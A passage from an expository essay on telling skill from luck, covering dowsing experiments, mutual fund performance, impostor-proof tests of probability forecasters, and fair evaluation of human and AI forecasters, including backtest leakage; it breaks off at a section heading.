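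Hans-Dieter Betz, one of the physicists, considered the result a success. In *Dowsing Successful*, a letter to a sceptics' magazine, Betz (1999) gives a p-value of 0.0007 for the 843 trials but admits that the individual hit rate was "exceedingly small". The physiologist Jim Enright re-examined the data in *Water dowsing* (Enright, 1995). He objected, as quoted in The Skeptic's Dictionary's *dowsing*, that the few dowsers who did well in one series usually did no better than the rest in their others. He also thought that the physicists had fitted their statistical method to the data. Betz replied that other methods gave significant results too, including one by Ertel, the psychologist who later reanalysed Carlson's figures. However, Ertel's analysis also found that guesses clustered at the mirror image of the pipe's position. If nobody predicted this before the test, it is at best a hypothesis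 for a future test.

Betz's case for the best dowser shows why a retest must be judged without the result that prompted it. This man's best run of ten trials had a p-value of 0.2%. But Psi Encyclopedia's *Dowsing*, which is more sympathetic to dowsers, counts 107 series of trials in the barn, and if all of them had been guesswork, the chance of at least one result that good would be about 19%. Betz answers that the man "reproduced his success" in three more runs, since the p-value for all 40 trials is still below 5%. That total includes the run that made him stand out. If the p-value for all four runs is just under 5%, the p-value for the other three is roughly 40%, so they add almost no evidence of skill.

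Enright's critique has a weak point too. He showed that even the six best dowsers would have done better by always naming the middle of the line. This is consistent with his view that they were guessing, although Betz thought it contradicted that view because one kind of guessing should not beat another. If the pipe is equally likely to be anywhere on a ten-metre line, a random guess misses by 3.3 metres on average and the midpoint by 2.5. But for the same reason, a dowser with a little real information could also do worse than the midpoint. Enright's comparison therefore shows that the dowsers were of no practical use in the barn, but not that they knew nothing.

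Enright and Betz also disagreed about how the 43 came to take part. Enright said that the physicists had picked them from about 500 people after preliminary tests. Many later accounts repeat this, and the McGill Office for Science and Society adds that the other 457 dropped out because they had done no better than chance. Betz denied that the 43 had been picked this way and said that they "came along, performed, and went away". In a reply printed with Betz's letter, Enright quoted the physicists' final report, in which they said that they had disregarded about 400 people from the pilot studies, but he conceded that he could not document that those people had done badly.

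Whether the dowsers were selected matters less than either man suggests. Choosing people by their scores in a preliminary test does not bias the main test, as long as those scores are left out of the result. It would even have helped the dowsers by removing some of the impostors. If, as Betz says, nobody was selected, the barn test was an ordinary test of self-declared dowsers, and he can more easily argue that impostors diluted the result.

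Betz has since written, in *Phänomen Rutengänger*, a chapter in a German handbook, that most people who believe they can dowse cannot show it, and that really successful dowsers are rare. His main example of a successful dowser is Hans Schröter, an engineer who looked for water on German aid projects. By Betz's account, well over 90% of about 1,000 wells that Schröter sited in Sri Lanka produced water, compared with barely 30% for conventional drilling. The Skeptic's Dictionary questions the comparison because Sri Lanka gets a great deal of rain. Betz answers that shallow wells there dry up every year, and that a deep well has to hit a crack in the rock to within about a metre.

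In one small contest, geologists chose 14 drilling sites in an area and Schröter then chose seven. Three of the geologists' wells and six of Schröter's reached the target of 100 litres a minute. If the nine good wells had fallen at random among the 21, Schröter would have had six or more of them only about once in 110 attempts. Luck is therefore not a very good explanation of this contest taken alone. However, the contest was not blind, since Schröter chose second and could see the landscape. People who write about dowsing also naturally pick out its most striking episodes.

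In a second controlled experiment, 40 blindfolded people dowsed on walkways in a field. Psi Encyclopedia reports 13 significant results, eight of them highly significant, and says that most of those eight people could repeat their results, Schröter best of all. If this means that 13 of the 40 people reached the 5% level, we would expect only two to do so by chance. But a repeat on the same walkway is not an independent test, because a blindfolded person may feel the same slope underfoot each time.

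A claim that a few dowsers are genuine, and that Schröter is one of them, is well suited to screening. Schröter, or whoever Betz considers his equal today, would next choose drilling sites in new areas, and an experienced local well-digger would choose the same number by eye. The drillers would then test all the sites without knowing who had chosen which.

### Skill and luck among fund managers

Finance researchers have the same problem with far more data. Some investment funds beat the market for years, and an investor wants to know how many of the funds' managers are skilled and how many are lucky. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated both numbers for 2,076 American share funds between 1975 and 2006.

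They measured each fund by its alpha, the return left after costs and allowing for the general market and three well-known patterns in share prices. If a fund's alpha is zero, its manager earns just enough to cover the fund's costs. The paper calls a fund skilled if its true alpha is positive and unskilled if it is negative, so an "unskilled" manager may pick shares well but charge too much.

The worked example assumes that 75% of funds have zero alpha, 23% are unskilled and 2% are skilled. A researcher looks for funds with results so good that only 5% of zero-alpha funds would match them. Zero-alpha funds that meet this standard by luck make up 75% × 5% = 3.75% of all funds. Skilled funds meet it 91% of the time, which adds 2% × 91% = 1.8%. About 5.6% of all funds therefore appear skilled, but two-thirds of those are merely lucky.

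The true share of funds with zero alpha is unknown, so the researchers estimate it from the mediocre funds. Each fund has a two-sided p-value, the chance that a zero-alpha fund would have a result at least as far from zero, in either direction. The p-values of zero-alpha funds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of skilled and unskilled funds are bunched near 0. Nearly all p-values above 0.6 must therefore belong to zero-alpha funds, and about 40% of zero-alpha funds should fall in that range. If 30% of all funds fall there, the share with zero alpha is about 30% ÷ 0.4 = 75%. The researchers can then calculate how many winners luck should produce and subtract that from the number observed.

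On the real data, Barras and colleagues found that 75.4% of funds had zero alpha, 24.0% were unskilled and 0.6% were skilled. The skilled group was about 12 funds, which is statistically indistinguishable from none. The skilled share had been 14.4% in early 1990. Before expenses, the skilled share over the whole period was 9.6%, so some managers picked shares well, but investors saw almost none of the benefit.

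As one would expect from the dilution formula, the method often counts funds with a modest positive alpha and noisy returns as zero-alpha funds, because their p-values are unremarkable. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, ran simulations with figures based on real funds and found that the method classified 65% of funds with a true alpha of 2% in either direction as zero-alpha. The estimate of 0.6% is therefore likely to be too low. The method would have the same problem with astrologers who have answered only 12 questions each.

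Barras and colleagues also ran the equivalent of a retest. At the start of each year from 1980 to 2006, they chose funds on their past results, using a stricter cut-off when they estimated that luck was producing more of the winners. They then measured the chosen funds' later returns, which had played no part in the selection. These funds had an average alpha of 1.45% a year, which was statistically significant. A count of past winners could not have shown this, because it would have mixed the lucky funds with the skilled ones.

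### Choosing a test to fit the claim

Claimants should say before the test roughly how many practitioners have the skill, because this determines what the organisers should measure.

| What the claimant asserts | What to measure | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners in general can do it | The group's average | An average well below the claimed hit rate |
| A sizeable minority can do it | The spread of individual scores | Too few high scores |
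| A few rare people can do it, or this person can | Scores in a retest, after screening | Winners who fall back to the chance rate |

When practitioners vouch for everyone in the sample, the group's average is enough to test their claim. The Skeptic's Dictionary describes a 1992 test in Kassel, Germany, in which some thirty dowsers had to say whether water was flowing through a buried pipe. All of them signed a statement that the test was fair and that they expected to be right every time, but they scored at chance. A few impostors could not have hidden such a skill, because even if half the dowsers had been guessing, the group would have been right 75% of the time.

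If the claim is that only a minority of practitioners have skill, each participant has to answer enough questions for a skilled individual to stand out. The twelve questions in the 2024 test were enough to give some evidence about people who are right half the time, but not about people who are right 30% of the time. Researchers should still report the average score, because if every participant had the same very slight skill, the spread of scores would be almost the same as if they were all guessing.

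Screening individuals is by far the most efficient way to look for rare talent. If 1% of people can do Carlson's task half the time, detecting their effect on the group's average takes about 500,000 answers. Giving 1,000 people about 50 questions each, then putting those who pass through two more rounds, takes about 55,000 answers and also identifies the skilled people. If nobody passes all three rounds, the organisers have good evidence against a skilled share of 1% in the group they screened, but little evidence against a share of one in 10,000.

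Some claimants will not say how common the skill is. The organisers can ask them to name one person whose failure they would accept as a failure of the method, and can then test that person repeatedly.

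## How a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a test

Unlike an astrologer's choice of chart in a matching test, a single forecast of a 30% chance of rain can't be marked right or wrong, whether or not it rains. People judge such forecasts by looking at many of them together, and some common ways of doing this will pass a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather.

### Calibration and the Brier score

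A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast and on about 90% of the days with a 90% forecast. Clients can then rely on the stated probabilities. But calibration doesn't prove skill. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

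The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for telling wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If it rains on 30% of days, always saying 30% scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, describe how the score splits into two parts. The calibration part measures how far the stated probabilities are from the frequencies. The refinement part is the score the forecaster would have got by stating those frequencies instead. In the following example it rains on 102 of 340 days:

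| Forecasts | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 100 days (rain on 90 of them), 5% on the other 240 (rain on 12) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 70% on the same 100 days, 20% on the other 240 | 0.028 | 0.06 | 0.088 |

The forecaster in the last row is badly calibrated but far more useful than the one who always says 30%.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave weather forecasters no reason for "hedging", or forecasting something other than what they believed. His score does this. If the true chance of rain is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* = *p*. Brier gave ten real forecasts as an example, for days of which three were rainy. They scored 0.095, compared with 0.21 for always saying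 30%. (Brier's own figures are twice as large, because he added the squared errors for rain and for no rain.)

A Brier score means little without something to compare it with. If an event has a 30% chance each time and nobody can know more than that, no forecaster can expect to score below 0.21. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) therefore consider such scores useful for comparing two forecasters but not for validating one.

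### Calibration without knowledge

To be calibrated, someone who always forecasts a 30% chance of rain has to know how often it rains. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even this, on any sequence of wet and dry days, including one that an opponent chooses to spoil the forecasts.

The forecaster has to make some choices at random. Otherwise an opponent who controls the weather and can predict each forecast, the rainmaker, could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. The forecaster can prevent this by tossing a coin that the rainmaker cannot see. For example, if it has rained too often on days with a 45% forecast and too seldom on days with a 55% forecast, the forecaster tosses the coin to choose between the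 two. Rain then worsens the record if the forecast was 45% and improves it if the forecast was 55%, while a dry day does the opposite. The rainmaker therefore cannot choose weather that is sure to make the record worse.

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knew the opponent's odds of choosing each move could always find a reply that at least breaks even on average. The theorem says that there must then be a single random strategy that breaks even against every opponent, and there is: choose each move a third of the time. The same holds for any two-player game with finitely many strategies. Hart applies it to forecasting as follows:

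1. The game lasts 1,000 days, and the forecaster may say only 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%.
2. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could work out the chance of rain each day and announce the nearest permitted figure. Rounding would cause an error of at most 5 percentage points, and luck would add at most another 5 on average.
3. Every strategy of the rainmaker therefore has a reply that keeps the expected calibration error to 10 points or less.
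4. By the minimax theorem, a single random strategy achieves this against every rainmaker, including one whose strategy the forecaster does not know.

According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true". The result has practical limits, though, because Hart's proof guarantees an error of at most 5 points only after 8,000 days, and of at most 1 point only after a million days.

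A tester can also check calibration on selected days. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall, but not on the odd days or the even days alone. But a forecaster who knows nothing can eventually pass these checks too. In their survey, Foster and Vohra describe a proof that a single random method can satisfy, in the long run, every such check that a computer program could carry out.

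### Why stricter tests can fail too

Calibration is one example of a general problem. Suppose a tester gives a verdict after a fixed number of days and wants anyone who states the true probabilities, whatever those are, to have at least a 95% chance of passing. This makes the test unlikely to fail a real expert. However, Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that an impostor who knows the rules of such a test can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the weather turns out to be.

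The argument is like Hart's. An impostor who knew the rainmaker's strategy could announce the probabilities that follow from it. These would be true, so the impostor would pass at least 95% of the time. Every strategy of the rainmaker therefore has a good reply, and by the minimax theorem there is one random method that works against them all. This is possible because the tester has promised to pass anyone who states the true probabilities, and any random mixture of weather patterns the rainmaker chooses could be the truth.

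Keeping the test secret does not necessarily help. If the tester picks a test at random from a list of suitable ones, the impostor can treat the whole list as a single test. The theorem proves that a method of passing exists, but it doesn't show that any forecaster is using one, and finding one may be very hard. Foster and Vohra cite a test, which Vohra designed with Lance Fortnow, that an impostor could pass only by factorising large numbers, a task hard enough that much encryption relies on its difficulty.

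### Paying for theories that can fail

Following Popper's criterion, a tester could instead pay only for theories that rule out some outcome, and fine the expert if that outcome occurs. Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) show in *Falsifiability* that this does not separate experts from impostors either.

The 2008 working paper of *Falsifiability* explains the idea with an urn. Suppose the balls in it can have 20 colours, and an expert has looked inside. The tester pays $100 to anyone who names a colour as absent from the urn, but charges a $1,000 fine if a ball of that colour is then drawn. Even if every colour is present, the rarest makes up at most 5% of the balls, so an expert who names it expects to lose at most $50 in fines and to gain at least $50 overall. An impostor who names a colour at random has exactly a 5% chance of being fined, whatever is in the urn, and so expects to gain $50.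 A fine above $2,000 would deter the impostor, but it would also deter an expert who had seen equal numbers of all 20 colours.

Collecting more data does not solve this. An impostor who wants a falsifiable theory of the weather can pick at random one of the 1,024 possible patterns of wet and dry days for the next ten days and declare it impossible. The impostor then does the same for the following 11 days, which have 2,048 possible patterns, and so on for ever. The theory always excludes something that could still happen, but the chance that any of the excluded patterns ever occurs is at most 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + … = 1/512, or about 0.2%, whatever the weather. Popper's criterion still distinguishes theories that can fail from theories that cannot, but a tester cannot use it to determine whether a theory's author knows anything.

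Olszewski and Sandroni also considered paying experts when the data support their theories, which fails for the same reason. But they found a contract with a fine that works, at least in principle. The expert announces a theory about the colours of swans, which the tester will observe one at a time. The tester then chooses a number *m* large enough that, under the expert's theory, the chance that the first non-white swan appears after at least *m* white ones is at most 1%. The expert receives $20 immediately but pays $1,000 if this happens.

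An expert who states the true probabilities expects to pay at most $10 in fines. An impostor can choose a theory at random, but for any method of choosing there is some large number that *m* will almost certainly not exceed. If the first non-white swan appears only after that many white ones, the impostor will almost certainly pay. An impostor who judges the offer by its worst case will therefore refuse it.

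The minimax theorem does not apply to this contract because the tester may wait for ever, which makes the number of strategies infinite. The same happens in a game where each player names a number and the higher one wins, since no single strategy is good against every opponent. The contract's practical value is doubtful. If the second swan is black, nobody pays a fine, so a less pessimistic impostor may accept the $20. Adding a deadline would make the contract useless, because the impostor could predict with certainty that the first non-white swan will appear the day after the deadline.

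### Using prior knowledge or a complete theory

A tester who knows something about the world can do better. Suppose the tester knows that a coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, and asks which. After 100 tosses the answer will almost certainly be clear, so an expert who knows the coin will pass. An impostor has a 50% chance of guessing right about one coin, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing right about all of ten coins. The minimax argument fails here because the tester has not promised to pass someone who says the two possibilities are equally likely.

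*A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (2013) does something similar with a much wider class of theories, those in which the order of the outcomes carries no information. It constructs a test that a correct forecaster will pass but that no impostor can be sure of passing. The drawback of any such restriction is that the tester may be wrong about the world. If the coin in the example is fair, the test does not allow an expert to say so.

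Another option is to ask the expert for a complete theory in advance, including forecasts for situations that may never arise. An election forecaster, for example, would have to say now what they would forecast for the next election if the favourite lost this one. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proved that an impostor can beat practically any test that uses only day-to-day forecasts and reliably passes someone who knows the true probabilities, even if the test runs for ever. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, constructed a test that uses the complete theory, and showed that no method of choosing a theory at random can guarantee a pass. They claim only that the test can catch an impostor, not that it is likely to, and they stop short of recommending it. According to Foster and Vohra, catching an impostor could also take an extremely long time.

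### Comparing rival experts

A client often has to choose between two forecasters. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking calibration separately for each combination of the two forecasters' predictions. On days when one says 70% and the other says 40%, the frequency of rain cannot match both. If one forecaster knows the true probabilities, the other will fail except in rather special circumstances.

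However, the better of two forecasters may still be poor. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives the example of a place where rain depends on the toss of a fair coin. One forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain and the other always gives 10%. After ten days, five of them rainy, the actual weather is about 135 times as likely under the first forecaster's probabilities as under the second's. The comparison correctly favours the first, although neither knows that the true chance is 50%.

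Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, design a contract that compares each expert with a rival. Each expert receives a small bonus, plus or minus an amount that depends on how much better or worse their Brier score is than the rival's. An expert who states the true probabilities expects to receive at least the bonus. An impostor who judges the contract by its worst case, and fears that the rival might know the truth, will refuse it. But if two impostors agree to make identical forecasts, each collects the bonus.

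Rivals must also not see each other's forecasts. Suppose the forecaster in the table who says 70% and 20% publishes first. A copier notices that it has rained on 90% of the days with a 70% forecast and on 5% of the others, and announces those figures instead. The copier's score will approach 0.06, beating the original forecaster's 0.088 without any knowledge of the weather. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating". Repeating the running averages works in the long run on any sequence of outcomes.

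### Experts who can learn

Most of this theory defines an expert as someone who already knows the true probabilities. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) instead define an expert as someone who can find out more. They prove that if experts cannot learn, every impostor would also accept any contract that every expert would accept. If experts can learn, a simple contract can make some impostors refuse.

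In one example, a medical treatment works either 75% or 25% of the time, and an expert can run a pilot study that has a 75% chance of pointing to the correct figure. The contract pays a fixed sum to anyone who says which result of the treatment, success or failure, is less likely, and fines them if that result occurs. The payment is $450, the fine is $1,000 and the pilot study costs $50. Someone who thinks the two figures equally likely, and cannot learn more, has a 50% chance of paying the fine and expects to lose $50. An expert who starts with the same opinion can run the pilot study, which reduces the chance of a fine to 37.5%, and expects to gain $25 after paying for it.

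An impostor who is convinced that the treatment works 75% of the time will still accept the contract, because he expects to pay the fine only a quarter of the time. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can attract all experts and deter all impostors, because an impostor can hold any opinion that an expert might hold. The tester also has to know roughly how much experts can learn and at what cost, and be able to set a large enough fine. The proof also assumes that people care only about average gains and losses, whereas many honest experts would hesitate to risk $1,000 for an expected profit of $25.

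These conditions are much easier to meet for a drug trial than for astrology, since nobody has established how much an astrologer can learn from a chart. The contract also relies on impostors knowing they are impostors, so Hyman, who believed in his palm readings, would presumably have signed it.

### Why a blind matching test is safe

A matching test avoids this problem because the organisers control the odds. If they put the right chart in a random place among four decoys, an impostor has a one in five chance of picking it, whatever method the impostor uses.

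This is consistent with Sandroni's theorem, because a matching test does not pass everyone who states the true probabilities. If charts contain no information about people, someone who says that each of the five charts has a 20% chance of being the right one is correct but still fails. That is fair, because the claimant promised to find the right chart. If the organisers asked for probabilities and checked only their calibration, anybody could pass by saying 20% every time.

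The guarantee depends on how the organisers choose the decoys as well as how they order them. For example, births are more common in the early morning, so if the organisers spread the decoys' birth times evenly around the clock, an impostor could gain a small advantage by favouring charts with early-morning births. Using the charts of other real people with similar backgrounds as decoys would remove this clue.

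### What this means for real events

A tester cannot shuffle elections or wars in this way. In the invented agreement about cabinet ministers, for example, the two sides assumed that ministers leave in 30% of quarters. If the figure rises to 50% in a turbulent year, an astrologer who names quarters at random will pass about one time in four instead of one in 200. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing in advance to set the pass mark according to the share of quarters in which ministers actually left that year.

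For probability forecasts, the organisers should require a better Brier score than some baseline, such as always stating the past frequency. No trick can guarantee success. If each event has a 30% chance and the forecaster knows nothing more, saying anything other than 30% makes the expected score worse. An expert who correctly says that nobody can improve on 30% will also fail, but the onus is on claimants to show that they can beat the baseline, and this expert doesn't claim to.

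An impostor can still beat a baseline by luck, especially if the events have a common cause. Someone who says 60% for every event, in a year when the frequency rises from 30% to 60%, will score 0.24 while the baseline scores 0.33. Even with 100 events, this could be one lucky guess about the year. The organisers should therefore choose the questions, spread them over unrelated subjects and several years, and collect everybody's forecasts before showing them to anyone.

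## Testing people and AI systems that forecast public events

Organisers have to judge a political forecaster over many events and against a baseline, because they cannot hide the real election result among four decoys. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades doing this. According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made it unclear what "expert" meant.

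### From political experts to superforecasters

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Many questions asked whether something would rise, fall or stay about the same. These experts would have passed almost any check of credentials, but the average one did little better than someone who gives all the outcomes equal probabilities, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

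From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence agency paid for a forecasting tournament between research teams, including one led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. Their team recruited thousands of volunteers, scored them for a year, and named the top 2% "superforecasters". Some of them had probably been lucky, so their scores on the next year's questions are much better evidence of skill. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% the following year, and that forecasters' scores correlated at about 0.65 from one year to the next.

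A correlation of 0.65 means that a forecaster well above average one year will, on average, keep about 65% of that lead the next year. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 27% of the top 2% would stay in that group. The actual figure was much higher, probably in part because the organisers had put the superforecasters in teams together, where they could share information. The second year's results therefore show that the winners were not just lucky, but they don't show how well each would have done alone.

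Because a year is a long time to wait to find out whether someone is qualified, Mark Himmelstein and colleagues developed *The forecasting proficiency test* (2024), a general assessment of forecasting ability. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) tries to shorten such testing by choosing which tasks to give each person. Organisers can mark these tasks immediately, for example by checking whether someone's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

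Such a test is useful for narrowing a large field. If its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later accuracy, the top tenth of scorers would be about 0.9 standard deviations more accurate than the average applicant, compared with 1.75 for the tenth who are actually most accurate. But someone who passes has not yet predicted anything, so the onus of proof is still on them. The link between scores and accuracy comes from studies of people and may not hold for AI systems.

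### How to run a fair test

The procedure is simple, though it takes patience:

1. The claimant says what kinds of events they can forecast, how far ahead, and which baseline they expect to beat.
2. Someone else chooses the questions. For each one, they write down the deadline, the source that will settle it, and who decides doubtful cases.
3. Everyone answers every question by the same time. A neutral person time-stamps the forecasts and keeps them hidden until the question closes.
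4. The organisers record the baseline's forecast at the same moment.
5. When a question reaches its scheduled date, the organisers apply a proper score, meaning one that rewards honest forecasts, such as the Brier score.
6. The verdict depends on one comparison, the average difference between the claimant's score and the baseline's. Both sides fix the number of questions and the pass mark in advance.

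If claimants chose the questions, they could score well without any skill. Someone who forecasts 2% for every disaster on a long list, each with a 2% chance of happening, will have an average Brier score of about 0.02, which looks excellent but is exactly what the baseline would score.

The baseline must cover the same questions, because some sets are easier than others. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has run contests for AI forecasting programs since 2024. The answer was "no" for 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring 2025 contest and 67% in the spring 2026 contest. Someone who knew only these percentages would have scored 0.16 in 2025 and 0.22 in 2026, where lower is better. A forecaster who scored 0.19 both times would have done worse than this baseline in 2025 and better in 2026.

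An average score can also hide how well a forecaster does on the questions a client cares about. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a test with 50 toss-up questions and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance, where lower scores are better. A forecaster who predicts the rare-event questions perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups scores about 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the toss-ups scores about 0.10 and wins. A client worried about rare disasters would need to ask for a separate score on those.

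Written rules do not prevent every dispute. In spring 2026 Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 questions. The people who decide on annulments should not know what the participants forecast, because they could then cancel questions that a participant they favour got wrong.

Scoring should also wait until the scheduled date, even if some questions are settled early. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions that each ask whether something will happen within ten years, each with a 20% chance. After one year, about two of the events will have happened, and none of the other questions can be settled yet. On those two, someone who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), while someone who correctly says 20% has 0.64. The better forecaster leads only after ten years, when the "no" answers also count, with a score of 0.16 against 0.25.

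### How many questions are enough

Suppose a forecaster's Brier score is better than the baseline's by 0.02 on average. By the formula for expected scores, this is roughly the advantage of someone who always knows the true probability over someone who is always 14 percentage points off. That would be valuable to many clients, but luck easily hides it. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 per question, a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power needs

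[(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.2 ÷ 0.02]² = 618,

or about 620 independent questions. The next table gives the number for other advantages, and the power of a test with only 100 questions.

| Average Brier advantage | Questions needed | Power with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 100 | 80% |
| 0.02 | about 620 | 26% |
| 0.01 | about 2,500 | 13% |

The questions also have to be independent. In 2024 Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a new strain of mpox by the end of the year. The answers all depended on how widely the virus spread, so a forecaster who made one lucky guess about that would get many of them right and appear skilled.

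Metaculus deals with this by giving related questions less weight. Each question in a group of *N* logically related ones counts as log₂(*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 1) of a question. Three related questions together count as 1.5, and 15 would count as 3.75. A test made up entirely of groups of 15 would therefore need about 2,500 questions to replace 620 independent ones. The formula is a rule of thumb, and Metaculus admits that people may reasonably disagree about the weights. Organisers should therefore set the weights when they publish the questions.

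Weighting questions can change a ranking considerably. In the first contest, one bot did badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms. When Metaculus counted these three together as 1.5 questions, the bot rose from 13th place to 6th. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions.

No such formula can deal with an event that affects most of the test. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that is a toss-up. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.25, whoever wins. A gambler picks a winner, answers 90% or 10% accordingly, and scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse, but the gambler will beat the honest forecaster half the time. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who had tried to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each answer as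 accurate as possible. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event can decide the result.

### Many entries and one winner

A company can do better than the gambler by entering two versions of its program, one for each possible winner of the election. One version is certain to do very well, and the company can advertise that one. Tipsters use the same trick with share forecasts, and a developer who tries many settings and reports only the best does the same thing unintentionally.

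Picking the best of many versions of a forecasting system can inflate its score by more than the skill people are looking for. With 100 independent questions and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the score per question, luck typically moves an average score by 0.02. If 65 versions are all exactly as good as the baseline and err independently, the best will beat it by about 0.047 on average. Real versions share news sources and often the same underlying model, so their errors overlap and the best one gains less. The remedy is again to name one version in advance or retest the winner.

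Betting profits raise the same problem. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports meeting a start-up founder who said an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a betting exchange for public events. Someone making fair bets without skill has at most a 35 in 2,000,000 chance of this, about 1 in 57,000. Alexander believed the founder. Luck would be a poor explanation if the founder had been picked before the betting began. But if 100,000 people tried, one or two might succeed by luck, and they would be more likely than the others to talk about it at a conference. A dated list of every bet from every account the company had used would be better evidence.

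### Leakage in tests of AI systems

Most AI forecasters use a language model, a program trained on a large collection of text. Developers don't want to wait months to learn whether a new version is better, so they often run a backtest. They ask the system about past events and try to keep it from using anything published after a chosen date, which Paleka and colleagues show is surprisingly hard.

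The choice of questions can reveal the answer. In 2021 people could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. But a forecaster who sees this question in a 2025 backtest, and knows that every question in the test has been settled, can deduce that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had been settled early and therefore needed no forecasting. In another set, at least 10% were trivial. Organisers can avoid this problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

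Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event are often worse tests of forecasting than questions written in advance, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak programs got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the same set right.

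Searches limited by date can leak answers too. Paleka and colleagues limited a search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo to January–September 2024. One page, dated 14 January, mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. People often update a web page without changing its date. Even correctly dated pages can give hints, because the search engine uses later information to rank them. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

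The model's training data may also include reports of the events. Developers publish a model's knowledge cutoff date but do not guarantee it. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it responded with the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues concede that this could have been a good guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. They suggest using only events at least a few months after the cutoff or, more safely, after the model's release.

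A model can have an advantage in a backtest, a test on past events, even if its training data don't include the outcomes. FutureSearch, a company that makes AI forecasters, runs backtests using saved copies of web pages. It found no sign in a sample of Claude Opus 5's searches that the model's training data included the outcomes. But those data ran closer to the test period than some rivals' did, so they covered more of the news of the time and may have helped the model search more effectively. More recent training data are useful in real forecasting, but they make a backtest a poor way to compare models whose data end at different times.

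Paleka and colleagues show with examples that leaks are common enough for a claimant to have to rule them out, but do not claim to have proved that leaks inflated any particular system's score. The best way to rule out leaks is to ask about events that have not happened yet, because then no document or model can contain the answer.

Systems can still copy forecasts on live questions. If a betting market or a crowd of forecasters has already put a probability on an event, a system with no skill of its own can match the crowd by looking up that probability. Paleka and colleagues suggest showing everyone the crowd's forecast and measuring only how much they improve on it.

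ForecastBench is a public comparison of AI systems and people as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up. Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026) instead tests whether forecasters beat the market prices they were given with the questions. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August, and 442 of those with enough settled questions scored worse than the price. None clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. They may well be equally good, but on these questions neither clearly added any information beyond the price.

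Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects on similar grounds to the claim that AI has matched superforecasters, arguing that an AI system that follows market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. It says that AI has not matched superforecasters in Good Judgment's work for clients, but admits that the sample is small.

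### How Metaculus compares bots with professionals

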